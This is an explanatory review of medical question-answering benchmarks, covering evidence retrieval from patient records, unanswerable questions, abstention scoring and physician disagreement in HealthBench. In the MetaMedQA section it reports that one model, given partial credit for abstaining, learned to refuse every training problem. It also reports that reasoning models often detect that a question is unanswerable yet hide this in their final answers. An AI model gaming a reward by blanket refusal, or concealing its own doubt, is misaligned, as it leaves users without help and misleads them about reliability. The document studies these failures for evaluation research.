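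The 2026 edition of ArchEHR-QA has 167 cases and scores four steps separately: rewriting the question, finding the evidence, answering, and matching each sentence of a clinician's answer to the note. *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports that its team came first in matching and third in answering by prompting off-the-shelf models. But answering was tested on only 47 cases (*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, 2026), so a few cases could change the ranking.

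Real records are also far longer than these excerpts. Cahoon and colleagues built their 508 questions from the records of 68 Stanford patients, with a median of 400 notes per patient. Answers from the best system they tested, which used Claude Opus 4.7, included 78% of the facts in the reference answers. In a sample of responses, 99.2% of the facts that systems gave appeared in the record. The main problem was therefore omission, which is most harmful when the missing fact would decide the treatment.

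### A blood test that reversed a decision

Another ArchEHR-QA case concerns a patient whose bile duct was blocked by stones and sludge. Doctors performed ERCP, passing a flexible tube through the mouth to reach the duct. The question in the forum post is whether medication could have flushed out the sludge instead. The clinician's reference answer describes what the doctors did during ERCP but doesn't address whether medication might have worked. The excerpt didn't contain enough information to answer that question, and ArchEHR-QA's organisers required each team to submit at least one run without outside knowledge.

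The same note contains a decision that would make a better test. At the first ERCP, the doctors put in a stent, a small tube that lets bile drain. They didn't cut the muscle at the duct's opening or remove the stones, because the patient's INR was too high. INR measures how slowly blood clots and is normally about 1. A high value means cutting could cause serious bleeding. Three days later the INR was 1.2, so they cut the muscle and took out the stones.

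A dataset builder could turn this into a pair of questions. The note doesn't give the first INR, so the value of 2.5 is invented.

| Patient's latest INR | Should the doctor cut the muscle and remove the stones now? |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | No. Place a stent to drain the bile and return when the blood clots normally |
| 1.2 | Yes |

As with the country in the statin example, a third version could leave out the INR, to test whether the system asks for it.

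ArchEHR-QA's labels don't identify this fact. The sentence about the raised INR is labelled only "supplementary", and the reference answer doesn't mention INR. This is reasonable because the question was why the patient needed ERCP, but it means relevance labels can't replace a patient context field. That field should record the deciding fact, its value and when it was measured. The time matters because both INR results are in the record, and a system that uses the older one will give the wrong advice. The entry also needs a guideline passage that gives the safe limit.

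### Records judged against guidelines

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines patient records with published standards. It applies each of 25 audit questions, written with clinicians, to 30 patients, making 750 cases. Some questions ask whether doctors followed a guideline, for example when reversing a blood thinner in a bleeding patient. The system searches the record and a fixed collection of guidelines, then answers yes or no, or reports that data are missing or that the case is medically ambiguous.

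One question is whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The usual sign is a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, of at least 0.3 mg/dL or to at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline. A rise from 1.0 to 1.4 mg/dL would count. If the patient is on long-term dialysis, the correct answer changes from "yes" to "medically ambiguous", because creatinine no longer reflects how well the kidneys work.

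Sixteen systems got between 65.3% and 76.1% of the cases right. The reference verdicts came mostly from a vote among three AI models, one of which, GPT-5.5, also got the highest score. Clinicians who checked a sample agreed with the verdict in all 46 cases where the models had been unanimous, but in only 18 of the 24 where the vote was two to one. At that rate, about 46 of the 183 split verdicts would be wrong, or 6% of the dataset, while the top five systems are within three percentage points of each other. The clinicians worked from the models' reports and didn't search the records themselves, so they could have missed facts that all three models had overlooked.

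It is unclear how much the benchmark tests the use of published evidence. When Chatrath and colleagues removed the guidelines from five systems, they found no reliable change in accuracy on a subset of 148 cases. The models may already have learned the guidelines in training, and some questions include part of the rule. The kidney question, for instance, includes an instruction not to apply the thresholds if creatinine doesn't reflect the patient's own kidney function.

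These questions are closer to clinical decisions than emrQA's, but they concern care that has already happened. An auditor can use the whole record, including how the patient fared, which a doctor deciding what to do next doesn't yet know.

### What anonymisation removes

Bardhan and colleagues point out that laws in most countries limit the sharing of patient records. Researchers therefore keep reusing a few American collections that have already been de-identified, meaning stripped of names and other identifying details. The most popular are n2c2 and MIMIC, which holds records from one Boston hospital. DiSCQ, ArchEHR-QA and CliniCARE-Bench all use MIMIC, so each adds new questions without covering another hospital. The patients are also mostly very ill. In ArchEHR-QA, 104 of the 134 cases come from intensive care, where doctors see few of the simple urinary infections that are common in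 primary care.

De-identification also changes dates. MIMIC shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount, which preserves the three days between the two ERCPs but changes the year. The note about the two blood pressure drugs has a date in September 2145. The aneurysm note dates the surgery to January 2025, but if the note comes from MIMIC's older version, as most of the cases do, the operation took place no later than 2012.

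Without the year a patient was treated, nobody can tell which guideline applied. CliniCARE-Bench's standards include an American heart failure guideline from 2022, but Chatrath and colleagues say the MIMIC patients date from 2008 to 2019. A doctor who followed the 2010 guidelines exactly could fail an audit against the 2022 version. When several AI judges graded the systems' work, one of the criteria they disagreed about most was about heart failure treatment and depended on the era. MIMIC's newer version places each patient within a three-year period, which helps identify the right guideline unless it changed during that period.

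Missing information about place causes a similar problem. To judge an antibiotic choice, a tester needs the resistance rates at the patient's hospital in the year of treatment. MIMIC's records come from a known hospital, but the exact year is missing. In a collection pooled from many hospitals, de-identification would normally remove the hospital's name as well.

Even de-identified records aren't freely available. To use ArchEHR-QA, a researcher must register with PhysioNet, a repository for medical data, and complete its training. The clinicians who checked CliniCARE-Bench also had to sign a data use agreement before seeing any evidence from the records. PhysioNet's terms forbid passing records to third parties, so researchers can't paste them into an ordinary chatbot. *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) explores an alternative, running the whole task on a single notebook computer. Chatrath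 and colleagues plan to publish their questions and scoring rules openly and to release the patient data only through PhysioNet.

A builder can avoid these restrictions by inventing the patient and choosing the year, the hospital and the INR. But invented records tend to be tidier than real ones, with fewer repeated notes, missing results and irrelevant details. A builder can also change one value in a real record. To raise the second INR in the bile duct case, the builder would also have to rewrite the sentence about the stones being removed and any later note that mentions the removal. Otherwise a system could find the original decision in the record and copy it.

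## MetaMedQA: questions that have no answer

If a clinician asks whether to remove a patient's bile duct stones but leaves out the INR, the best reply is to ask for it. Few of the datasets described so far can reward that reply, because the builders of datasets such as BioASQ and RealMedQA mostly kept questions that had an answer. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaMedQA, a medical exam with unanswerable questions mixed in.

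### Three reasons a question has no answer

A question can lack a supportable answer because nobody has done the research, the person asking left out a fact, or the question assumes something false.

| Reason | Example | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Research is lacking | Does a drug help children under five, when every trial enrolled adults? | Say that no trial has tested this, and what weaker evidence there is |
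| A needed fact is missing | How much prednisone should I give a dog whose dose is 5 mg per kilogram? | Ask what the dog weighs |
| The premise is false | Which antibiotic clears influenza fastest? | Explain that antibiotics don't work on viruses |

The dog example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes missing facts from missing research by whether more detail would make the question answerable. The dog's weight is enough to determine the dose, but no further detail about the four-year-old patient would help, because nobody has run the trial needed to answer that question.

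"I don't know" is an acceptable reply to all three questions, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do next. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) sorts unanswerable questions into much the same groups. It trained a model with a reward of 0.3 points for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly naming what was missing. A dataset could use the same scoring if its builders recorded why each question is unanswerable and, where a fact is missing, which one.

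### From licensing exam to MetaMedQA

MetaMedQA has 1,373 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 1,273 are in the style of the US licensing exam and come from MedQA. Each question has four ordinary options, followed by "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer".

| Correct option | Questions |
|---|---|
| One of the four ordinary options | 1,096 |
| "None of the above" | 115 |
| "I don't know", exam questions | 62 |
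| "I don't know", fictional organ | 100 |

Griot and colleagues altered some exam questions so that none of the four ordinary options was right. Those questions still have an answer, but it isn't listed. The 62 questions with "I don't know" as the correct option are presumably the malformed ones, which lack facts needed to answer them. Some of these refer to images or other media that the system doesn't receive.

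The other 100 concern the Glianorex, an organ that doesn't exist. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented it for a separate study, to find out how far models rely on memorised knowledge and exam technique. They had language models write textbooks and multiple-choice questions about the organ. In MetaMedQA, these questions have a false premise.

MetaMedQA's labels are not fully reliable. MedQA's questions and answers have been public for years, so a model may have memorized the official answer to a question whose picture is missing. Newer models may also have been trained on the Glianorex questions, with one of the four ordinary options marked correct. And when a question is about an organ that doesn't exist, "None of the above" is a reasonable choice, but MetaMedQA counts it as wrong.

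### Seventeen out of 162

In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) tested two models on the whole set in September 2026. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, reads a case and assigns a probability to each option it is given, rather than writing text. They ran the other model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, once with reasoning, meaning that it worked through each problem before answering, and once without.

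| | Jev | GPT-6 Sol, reasoning | GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when an ordinary option was right | 86.5% | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| Chose "None of the above" when it was right | 62 of 115 | 85 of 115 | 80 of 115 |
| Chose "I don't know" when it was right | 17 of 162 | 14 of 162 | 7 of 162 |
| Chose "I don't know" in total | 18 | 16 | 9 |

The last two rows give the two standard measures of abstention:

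precision = correct abstentions / all abstentions

recall = correct abstentions / all questions on which the system should abstain

Jev declined to answer 18 questions and was right to decline 17 of them, a precision of 94%. It should have declined 162, so its recall was only 10%. GPT-6 Sol had a precision of 88% and a recall of 9% with reasoning, and a precision of 78% and a recall of 4% without it. The difference in recall between Jev and GPT-6 Sol with reasoning could easily be due to chance.

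Researchers often combine precision and recall into F1, the score that ArchEHR-QA uses for citations, but F1 is misleading here. A system that replied "I don't know" to all 1,373 questions would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 12%, for an F1 of 0.21. That is higher than the 0.19 scored by Jev, which gets most of the exam right.

A weakness of precision is that it depends on the share of unanswerable questions in the test. Liang and colleagues also report how often a system says "I don't know" to an answerable question, which doesn't depend on that share. Jev did this once in 1,096 questions and GPT-6 Sol twice in each run, so neither model is close to being too cautious.

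The results for the fictional organ depend on which replies count as abstention.

| Choice on the 100 Glianorex questions | Jev | GPT-6 Sol, reasoning | GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary option | 52 | 63 | 40 |
| "None of the above" | 38 | 28 | 56 |
| "I don't know" | 10 | 9 | 4 |

Under MetaMedQA's scoring rule, GPT-6 Sol did better with reasoning than without it, scoring 9 rather than 4. But if the aim is to avoid stating made-up facts about a fictional organ, it did better without reasoning, when it rejected all four ordinary options 60 times, compared with 37 times with reasoning.

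The models picked an ordinary option on 52 to 55 of the 62 exam questions. Some of those picks may be remembered answers or sensible guesses from the remaining text.

GPT-6 Sol identified a missing option far more often than it gave an "I don't know" response. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), which reanalyses MetaMedQA using two other OpenAI models, argues for treating these as separate abilities. A single score combining both would hide the difference.

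### What a test without a warning measures

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho didn't tell either model that some questions had no answer. They asked which option was correct and told GPT-6 Sol to return that option's letter. In an ordinary exam, a candidate given those instructions should guess when unsure, because a blank answer scores zero.

Older results from Griot and colleagues show that GPT-4o recognised 6 of the 162 questions (3.7%) with a plain prompt and between 72 and 84 (44.4% to 51.8%) with prompts that warned it. The model's knowledge was the same each time, so an inability to recognise these questions doesn't explain most of the original failure. GPT-4o still missed about half of them when warned.

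Other studies also suggest that models detect more unanswerable questions than their answers indicate. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often detect that a problem has no solution but still don't indicate this in their answers. Similarly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that models' reasoning contained expressions of doubt, but their final answers were definite.

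An unwarned test therefore measures what a model does when the prompt doesn't mention abstaining. This is a fair test of a general chatbot, since few doctors will mention that their question may have no answer. A warned test is a better guide to what a clinical tool could achieve, because the tool's developer can put a standing warning in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Nobody has published warned results for Jev or GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA, so their 4% to 10% shouldn't be compared with GPT-4o's 44% to 52%.

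The wording of the warning also affects how well a model abstains. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on maths problems that ended with a sentence about how cautious to be. On AbstentionBench, its average F1 for abstention was 0.472 with one of the bolder sentences and 0.677 with the most cautious. So two papers that use different prompts can easily reach different conclusions about the same model.

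Jev's developer presents the probabilities Jev gives as the measure of its uncertainty. A hospital could send every answer with a probability below, say, 80% to a clinician, whether or not Jev picked "I don't know". Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho didn't check whether the unanswerable questions got low probabilities, so Jev may be better at flagging them than its recall suggests.

### Taking out the deciding fact

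In practice, a question is more likely to omit something important about a real patient than to mention a made-up organ. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (January 2026), Machcha, Yerra and colleagues built a dataset called MedAbstain to test this. They took about 2,000 questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in each question, chose the one whose loss would most hinder a reader, and rewrote the question without it. Each question came in four versions, with or without the fact and with or without an option to abstain.

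Human judges looked at the altered versions of 50 questions and decided, for 49 of them, whether a clinician would decline to answer or ask for more information.

| | Judges: should abstain | Judges: could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model abstained | 5 | 2 |
| Model answered | 33 | 9 |

The judges thought abstention appropriate in 38 of the 49 cases (78%). In the other 11, enough information remained to answer confidently. If a dataset builder labelled every altered question "unanswerable" without human review, roughly one label in five would be wrong.

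The model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, abstained on 5 of the 38 questions that lacked an essential fact (a recall of 13%) and on 2 of the 11 that didn't (18%). Its precision was 5/7, or 71%, from which Machcha and colleagues conclude that it rarely abstains unnecessarily. But 78% of these questions called for abstention, so a system that abstained at random would have a precision of about 78%. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but it contains no sign that the model could tell the two groups apart.

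The results across the full dataset are slightly more favourable, with models generally abstaining most often when the fact was missing. Yet offering the option to abstain raised their uncertainty much more than removing the fact did. A careful clinician's uncertainty would rise more when the fact was removed, since the option to abstain doesn't change what she knows about the patient.

The instructions may have lowered recall here too. In the standard prompt, the model was told that one option was correct and asked to make its "best effort" to select it. The dataset also kept the original answer as the correct one after the fact needed to reach it had been removed. A model therefore scored higher on accuracy if it guessed the original answer to an altered question than if it sensibly abstained.

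### Why answerable questions belong in the test

Jev's 94% precision is stronger evidence than the Qwen model's 71% that a system can recognise unanswerable questions, though both look respectable. Only 12% of MetaMedQA's questions call for "I don't know", so Jev could not have reached 94% by abstaining at random. A test needs plenty of answerable questions to show that a system recognises unanswerable ones.

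If a test has only unanswerable questions, a model can get a perfect score by refusing every question. Models can learn to do this. When Arora and colleagues used a standard training method that gave partial credit for abstaining, one model ended up abstaining on every problem in its training set.

In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets, totalling more than 35,000 questions, and labelled each question for whether a system should abstain. Their six categories of reasons to abstain include unknown answers, missing context and false premises. For three of the datasets, on maths and science, they took questions that began with some background and paired each one with a copy that had all the background deleted. This is cruder than removing one fact, but it leaves much less doubt that the copy is unanswerable.

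The 20 models tested generally had high precision, so they differed mainly in recall. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did no better than small ones. Extra training in reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved recall without much loss of precision. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but GPT-6 Sol's results on MetaMedQA suggest that the problem persists.

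Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as abstention if it expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or answers only part of the question. This definition suits medicine better than a multiple-choice option does, because a good reply to an incomplete question often gives general advice and then asks for the missing fact. It is also harder to score. Their judge, a small language model, agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so a gap of a few points between two systems could come from the judge's errors.

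The best comparison for a clinical question that lacks a necessary fact is usually the same question with that fact restored, as in the bile duct case with and without the INR. A system should get credit only if it handles both versions correctly.

### RxWhyQA: reasons that aren't in the notes

A clear question can also be unanswerable because the person who knew the answer didn't write it down. *Development of an Extractive Clinical Question Answering Dataset* (Moon, He and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar approach to emrQA. Its dataset, RxWhyQA, contains questions about why patients received particular drugs, and comes from hospital notes labelled for a 2018 competition on harmful drug effects. In 46,278 of its 96,939 entries (48%), the note names the drug but gives no reason for it, so the system should decline to answer.

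One note lists only mirtazapine, 15 mg at bedtime, and doesn't give the reason this patient takes it. Depression is a good guess because mirtazapine is an antidepressant, but doctors also prescribe it for poor sleep or appetite. A system that reports depression as a fact could add a diagnosis that the patient has never had.

Moon and colleagues' system, built on a small language model from before the chatbot era, scored an F1 of 0.93 on the unanswerable questions but only about 0.5 on the answerable ones. Much stronger models had poor recall on MetaMedQA, but this task is easier in two ways. The researchers trained the system on thousands of examples in which declining was correct, and set its threshold for declining on a separate sample. The notes also contain strong clues. When there is a reason, it appears in the same sentence as the drug 72% of the time, and in the same or a neighbouring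 sentence 90% of the time, so a system can do well by checking whether anything near the drug's name looks like an illness.

The labels may also mix two kinds of unanswerable question. Penicillins are among the five most common drugs in the unanswerable entries, and hospital notes often mention penicillin because the patient is allergic to it. If that is why it appears here, the question "Why was penicillin prescribed?" has a false premise, and the right reply is that the patient never received it. RxWhyQA gives it the same label as the mirtazapine question.

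In every case, "unanswerable" means only that this note doesn't contain the reason. An earlier note or a phone call to the prescribing doctor might supply it.

### Speech therapy after a brain injury

These tests do little to assess how systems handle the unanswerable questions that Kell and colleagues stressed in 2021, which are sensible and supply every needed fact but which research hasn't settled. MetaMedQA's 162 items appear to include no such questions.

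Models did better on AbstentionBench's category for unknown answers than on its other categories, but the dataset on which they were nearly perfect covers general knowledge. A question that nobody could possibly answer often sounds odd, while an untested treatment may sound ordinary, and a model will have read many pages by people who use it every day. The nearest medical evidence comes from Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's run of PubMedQA, in which Jev recognised only 15 of the 55 abstracts labelled "maybe", and GPT-6 Sol with reasoning recognised 14.

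Kell and colleagues gave "Does speech and language therapy help dysarthria after a brain injury?" as their example of a question with no relevant studies. Dysarthria is slurred or unclear speech caused by poor muscle control. Their source was a Cochrane review by Sellars, Hughes and Langhorne (2002).

Mitchell, Bowen and colleagues replaced that review in 2017 with an updated version, *Interventions for Dysarthria Due to Stroke and Other Adult-acquired, Non-progressive Brain Injury*, which included five randomised trials and found limited evidence that treatment might have an immediate benefit. A system that followed the 2021 paper and replied "no relevant studies" would have given an answer that had been wrong for at least four years.

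Nearly all the people in the newer review's five trials had had a stroke, so there is still almost no direct evidence for a patient whose speech is slurred after a head injury, such as one from a car accident. The original question should therefore be treated as two, one about stroke and one about head injury. A dataset that only changed the label from "unanswerable" to "answerable" would mislead clinicians treating head injuries.

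The answer may soon change again. The searches for *Interventions for dysarthria due to stroke* date from May 2016. *How do we measure dysarthria after stroke?*, a review of measurement tools, searched trial registers in March 2024 and found studies that could go into an update.

### Turning empty reviews into test questions

Cochrane reviews that find no eligible studies are often called empty reviews. MedEvidence excludes them, which makes sense because the systems it tests have to read the studies. Its "insufficient data" answer covers only outcomes that are missing from reviews that include studies.

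Empty reviews would be a good source of questions for a test of abstention. Specialists thought each question important enough to spend months on, so it is unlikely to be silly. The review also documents the search. A builder could work like this:

1. Turn the review's stated objective into a question that a clinician might ask.
2. Record which studies would have counted, where the reviewers looked and on what date.
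3. Repeat the search up to the present.
4. Write a reference answer that says what is missing, describes any weaker evidence and suggests what to do meanwhile.
5. Add a similar question from a review that did find trials, as the answerable comparison.

The reference answer should be worded narrowly, such as "no randomised trials", because reviewers rarely find that there are no studies at all. Sellars and colleagues, for example, reported no trials "of the required standard" of speech therapy for dysarthria, which leaves open whether weaker studies exist. A system that describes a small uncontrolled study and says how weak it is gives a better answer than one that says there are no studies. A grader who marked the better answer wrong for failing to abstain would penalise the system for finding more evidence.

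No search can prove even the narrow claim that no trial exists, because a trial may be unpublished, or in a language or database that the reviewers didn't cover. A question-answering system has the same problem, with less time and usually fewer databases. It can honestly report that it found no trials, but this gives a clinician little reason to believe that none exist unless the system also cites a thorough review that found none. A scoring rubric should therefore give extra credit for such a citation.

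Labels based on missing research can also go out of date, unlike most of the others. Questions about the fictional Glianorex will stay unanswerable, as will a question that omits the dog's weight. But a single new trial can make "no randomised trials" false, and systems that find the trial will then lose marks. This is a bigger problem when testing systems that search the web, because they are the most likely to find it.

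Repeating each search once or twice a year would identify questions that have since been answered. Writing a date into the question, for example by asking what was known in May 2016, would be less work, but it would test whether a system can ignore recent evidence, which no clinician wants it to do. Questions removed from the set could still be useful. The dysarthria question, with its 2002 and 2017 answers side by side, would now be a good test of whether a system still says there is no evidence after some has appeared.

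## HealthBench: how often physicians disagree about an answer

A program can count how often a system picks "I don't know", but a person, often a physician, has to judge whether a written reply asked for the right missing fact. Physicians often disagree. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with physician-written scoring criteria, includes thousands of individual judgements by physicians of models' replies. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), Borgohain and Mariathas analysed these judgements to find out where the disagreement comes from.

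### What the physicians judged

Each case in this analysis consists of a conversation, a model's reply and one criterion, such as whether the reply is free of factual errors. A physician reads all three and marks the criterion "met" or "not met". In total, 186 physicians gave 60,896 labels on 29,511 cases. Most cases (94.1%) have labels from exactly two physicians, and the rest have labels from up to five.

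The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They chose "met" 77% of the time, so two people choosing at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Cohen's kappa is therefore a little under 0.4. RealMedQA's checkers had a similar kappa when they judged whether a recommendation answered a student's question.

The labels cover only 34 criteria, all general enough to apply to many conversations. They don't show how well physicians agree on criteria written for one patient, such as whether a reply gives the right dose.

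### Incomplete questions cause more disagreement than hard ones

Through a separate process, physicians had classified some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these classifications to 8,526 cases.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

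The reported odds ratio for this gap is 2.55. The odds of disagreement are the share of cases where physicians split divided by the share where they didn't. For incomplete or unclear questions, the odds are 28.0/72.0, or 0.39, and for questions with no uncertainty they are 13.2/86.8, or 0.15. The first is about 2.55 times the second. Physicians disagreed 2.1 times as often on the incomplete or unclear questions (28.0% against 13.2% of cases), not 2.55 times as often.

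One possible reason real medical ambiguity made no difference is that two physicians can both know the research is unsettled and agree that a good reply should say so. But when a fact is missing, each may fill the gap differently. If a question about bile duct stones omits the INR, one physician might assume normal clotting and approve a reply that recommends removing the stones now, while another marks it down for not asking.

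If physicians had disagreed on the incomplete questions only as often as on the clear ones, about 500 of the roughly 1,640 disagreements in this group would not have occurred. Borgohain and Mariathas call the effect modest because the type of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, but that figure makes the effect look smaller than it is.

That is a best case, because the physicians may have applied different criteria to the incomplete questions. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate of any group, at 30.0%, and the comparison doesn't adjust for differences in criteria.

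A question should include every fact that its answer depends on, unless it tests whether the system notices that a fact is missing. In that case, the criterion should name the missing fact, because two physicians are more likely to agree on whether a reply "asks for the latest INR" than on whether it "seeks relevant context".

### How much of the variance is disagreement

In the best-known result of their analysis, Borgohain and Mariathas report that 81.8% of the variance in the labels lies in the individual case. They conclude that the limit on physicians' agreement is "largely structural".

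The statistical model estimates how lenient each physician is, which accounts for 2.4% of the variance, and how easy each criterion is to meet, which accounts for 15.8%. The remaining variance includes real differences between good and bad replies, because the model has no term for the reply that the physicians were judging.

Suppose two equally lenient physicians judge ten replies on the same criterion and agree that seven meet it and three don't. The model would assign all of the variance to the remainder, even though the physicians never disagreed.

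The published figures allow a rough correction. For yes-or-no labels, the variance among physicians judging the same case is half the chance that two of them differ. That chance is about 0.22, so the variance is about 0.11, out of a total of 0.181. Subtracting 0.004 for differences in leniency leaves about 0.106 for disagreement over particular cases, compared with the remainder of 0.148.

| Source of variance in the labels | Approximate share |
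|---|---|
| How lenient the physician is | 2% |
| How easy the criterion is to meet | 16% |
| Differences between cases that both physicians saw | 23% |
| Disagreement about the same case | 59% |

More than a quarter of the 81.8% therefore reflects agreement among physicians about which replies were better. Disagreement is still the largest source of variance, but it is less than 81.8% of the total.

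The small share attributed to leniency rules out the possibility that a few unusually harsh or generous physicians caused the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They also found no significant difference in rates between any two medical specialties. Physicians disagreed most about borderline replies, but this is partly an artifact of using the same labels to measure both the quality of a reply and the disagreement about it.

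### What two physicians per case can't show

If 90% of all physicians would mark a criterion as met, two chosen at random will still disagree 18% of the time. If physicians are evenly divided, two chosen at random will agree half the time. Whether two physicians agree is therefore only weak evidence of whether a case is clear or contested.

Luck also makes disagreement hard to predict. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases physicians would disagree on, using features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion, and did only slightly better than chance. Some of their predictions would have been wrong even if they had known exactly how divided physicians were on every case.

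No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement could come from physicians who would have labeled the same case differently on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had diagnosed with atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer) and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Recruiting more physicians would average out this inconsistency, but if physicians hold lasting differences of opinion, it would only measure the split more precisely.

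In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) looked at the 5,105 HealthBench replies that two physicians had checked for factual errors. The physicians disagreed on 1,258 of them (24.6%), which gives a kappa of about 0.26. HealthBench's automatic grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. But even unanimous labels can be wrong, and Kaul and Khurshid show that the same labels are consistent with a grader that is right anywhere from 66.2% to 100% of the time. Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range would take evidence from outside the labels, such as a source for each disputed fact.

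### Whole answers or single sentences

How much physicians agree also depends on how much text they judge at once. For *CQA-Eval* (2025), Bologna, Pan and colleagues had physicians rate 300 answers to patients' questions, both as a whole and sentence by sentence. Three physicians rated each answer.

| Quality | Kappa, whole answer | Kappa, single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
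| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The version of kappa used here tends to give higher values than Cohen's when most labels are the same, so these figures aren't comparable with HealthBench's, though the differences within the table are still informative. A physician can spot a false statement by reading one sentence, but has to consider the rest of the answer to judge relevance. Physicians agreed poorly about risks either way, perhaps because they must decide which warnings are missing.

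Rating individual sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 seconds for rating the answer as a whole. Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sentences gave similar results to rating six, at about half the cost. They also found that only 4 of 14 earlier studies with expert ratings reported how well the experts agreed.

### Majority vote, discussion or every label

A dataset builder can resolve conflicting labels by majority vote. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* for MedQADE, a set of short answers to German medical exam-style questions. Two physicians judged most of the answers as correct or incorrect, using a reference answer. Of these 18,000 answers, 2,770 had no majority, so another physician voted on them, which settled 2,537. In the full dataset, 2.0% of answers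 remained unlabelled.

The method is quick and leaves few gaps, but one physician's vote decided 14% of those 18,000 labels. A different tie-breaker might have reversed many of them. Philipp and colleagues include the individual ratings in their data, so users can check which labels were close.

MedQADE also let physicians decline to judge an answer. The typical physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. HealthBench's physicians had to choose "met" or "not met", so some of their disagreements may have been between a confident physician and one who was guessing.

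When three people label a reply, two who usually agree can also decide most of the majority labels. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the author and two independent clinicians labelled 50 replies. The author and one clinician agreed so closely that the majority label mostly matched the author's. The paper therefore uses the two clinicians' separate labels as its main reference.

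Adjudication, in which the physicians discuss a case or a senior colleague decides, can show why they disagreed. One physician may have missed a line in the conversation, or the criterion may be unclear, in which case the builder can rewrite it. But discussion takes longer than voting, and the group may simply defer to its most senior member. If the builder drops the questions the group can't settle, as PubMedQA's builders did, the dataset loses some of its hardest questions. Keeping the labels from before the discussion at least preserves a record of the disagreement.

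The remaining option is to keep every label and score a reply by the share of physicians who approved it. Borgohain and Mariathas favour this because it separates a system that is wrong from one whose answer a minority of physicians support. The method needs far more than two labels per case. Even if seven out of ten physicians approve a reply, the share of all physicians who would approve it could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. The method also suits matters of judgement better than matters of fact. A reply with a dangerous dose shouldn't get partial credit just because three out of ten physicians missed the error.

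### The case for guidelines and the case for experts

A builder can avoid some of these disputes by taking the criteria from guidelines. *GAPS* (2025) presents a benchmark built this way and criticizes HealthBench for not formally linking its criteria to the strength of the medical evidence. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) warn that relying on expert opinion can build regional biases and individual habits into a benchmark. They propose linking criteria to dated versions of guidelines with GRADE ratings, and allowing exceptions when the context calls for them.

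The strongest argument for guidelines is that anyone can check a disputed label against a published text, as with Zhao and colleagues' criteria. Guideline panels can also draw on research that an individual physician hasn't read. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that primary care physicians working without AI wrote plans that fully met the published guidance in about 61% of clinic cases, but in only 30% of specialist cases. A physician judging replies outside her field could have the same gaps in knowledge.

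The strongest argument for experts is that guidelines can't anticipate every patient. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen ankles. She was taking diltiazem, a heart drug that can cause swelling, and furosemide, which treated the swelling but lowered her potassium. Her doctor recognised the chain of side effects, replaced the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and she improved. Given the same facts, OpenEvidence produced a "guideline-directed" plan that increased the furosemide and added other drugs.

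This is one published success, and guidelines may still have been useful. ChatGPT for Clinicians, which also drew on guidelines and drug labels, recommended stopping diltiazem because it can worsen this type of heart failure, but it missed the link between the drug and the swelling. A rubric written only from guidelines would probably reward stopping the diltiazem but not working out why her ankles were swollen.

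Guidelines and expert opinion also overlap more than this debate suggests. BMJ Best Practice, the source for Bergamaschi and colleagues' cases, uses expert opinion where evidence is scarce. In HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark written by clinicians, Kaul and Khurshid could trace about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions to a guideline or similar document. A benchmark builder could attach the supporting passage to each criterion that has one and label the others as expert opinion, with the number of physicians who agreed.

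Kaul and Khurshid would prefer to judge treatment advice by what happened to real patients. Among 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, they found only 16 reusable treatment benchmarks based on patient outcomes.

### ClinConsensus and its 30 criteria per case

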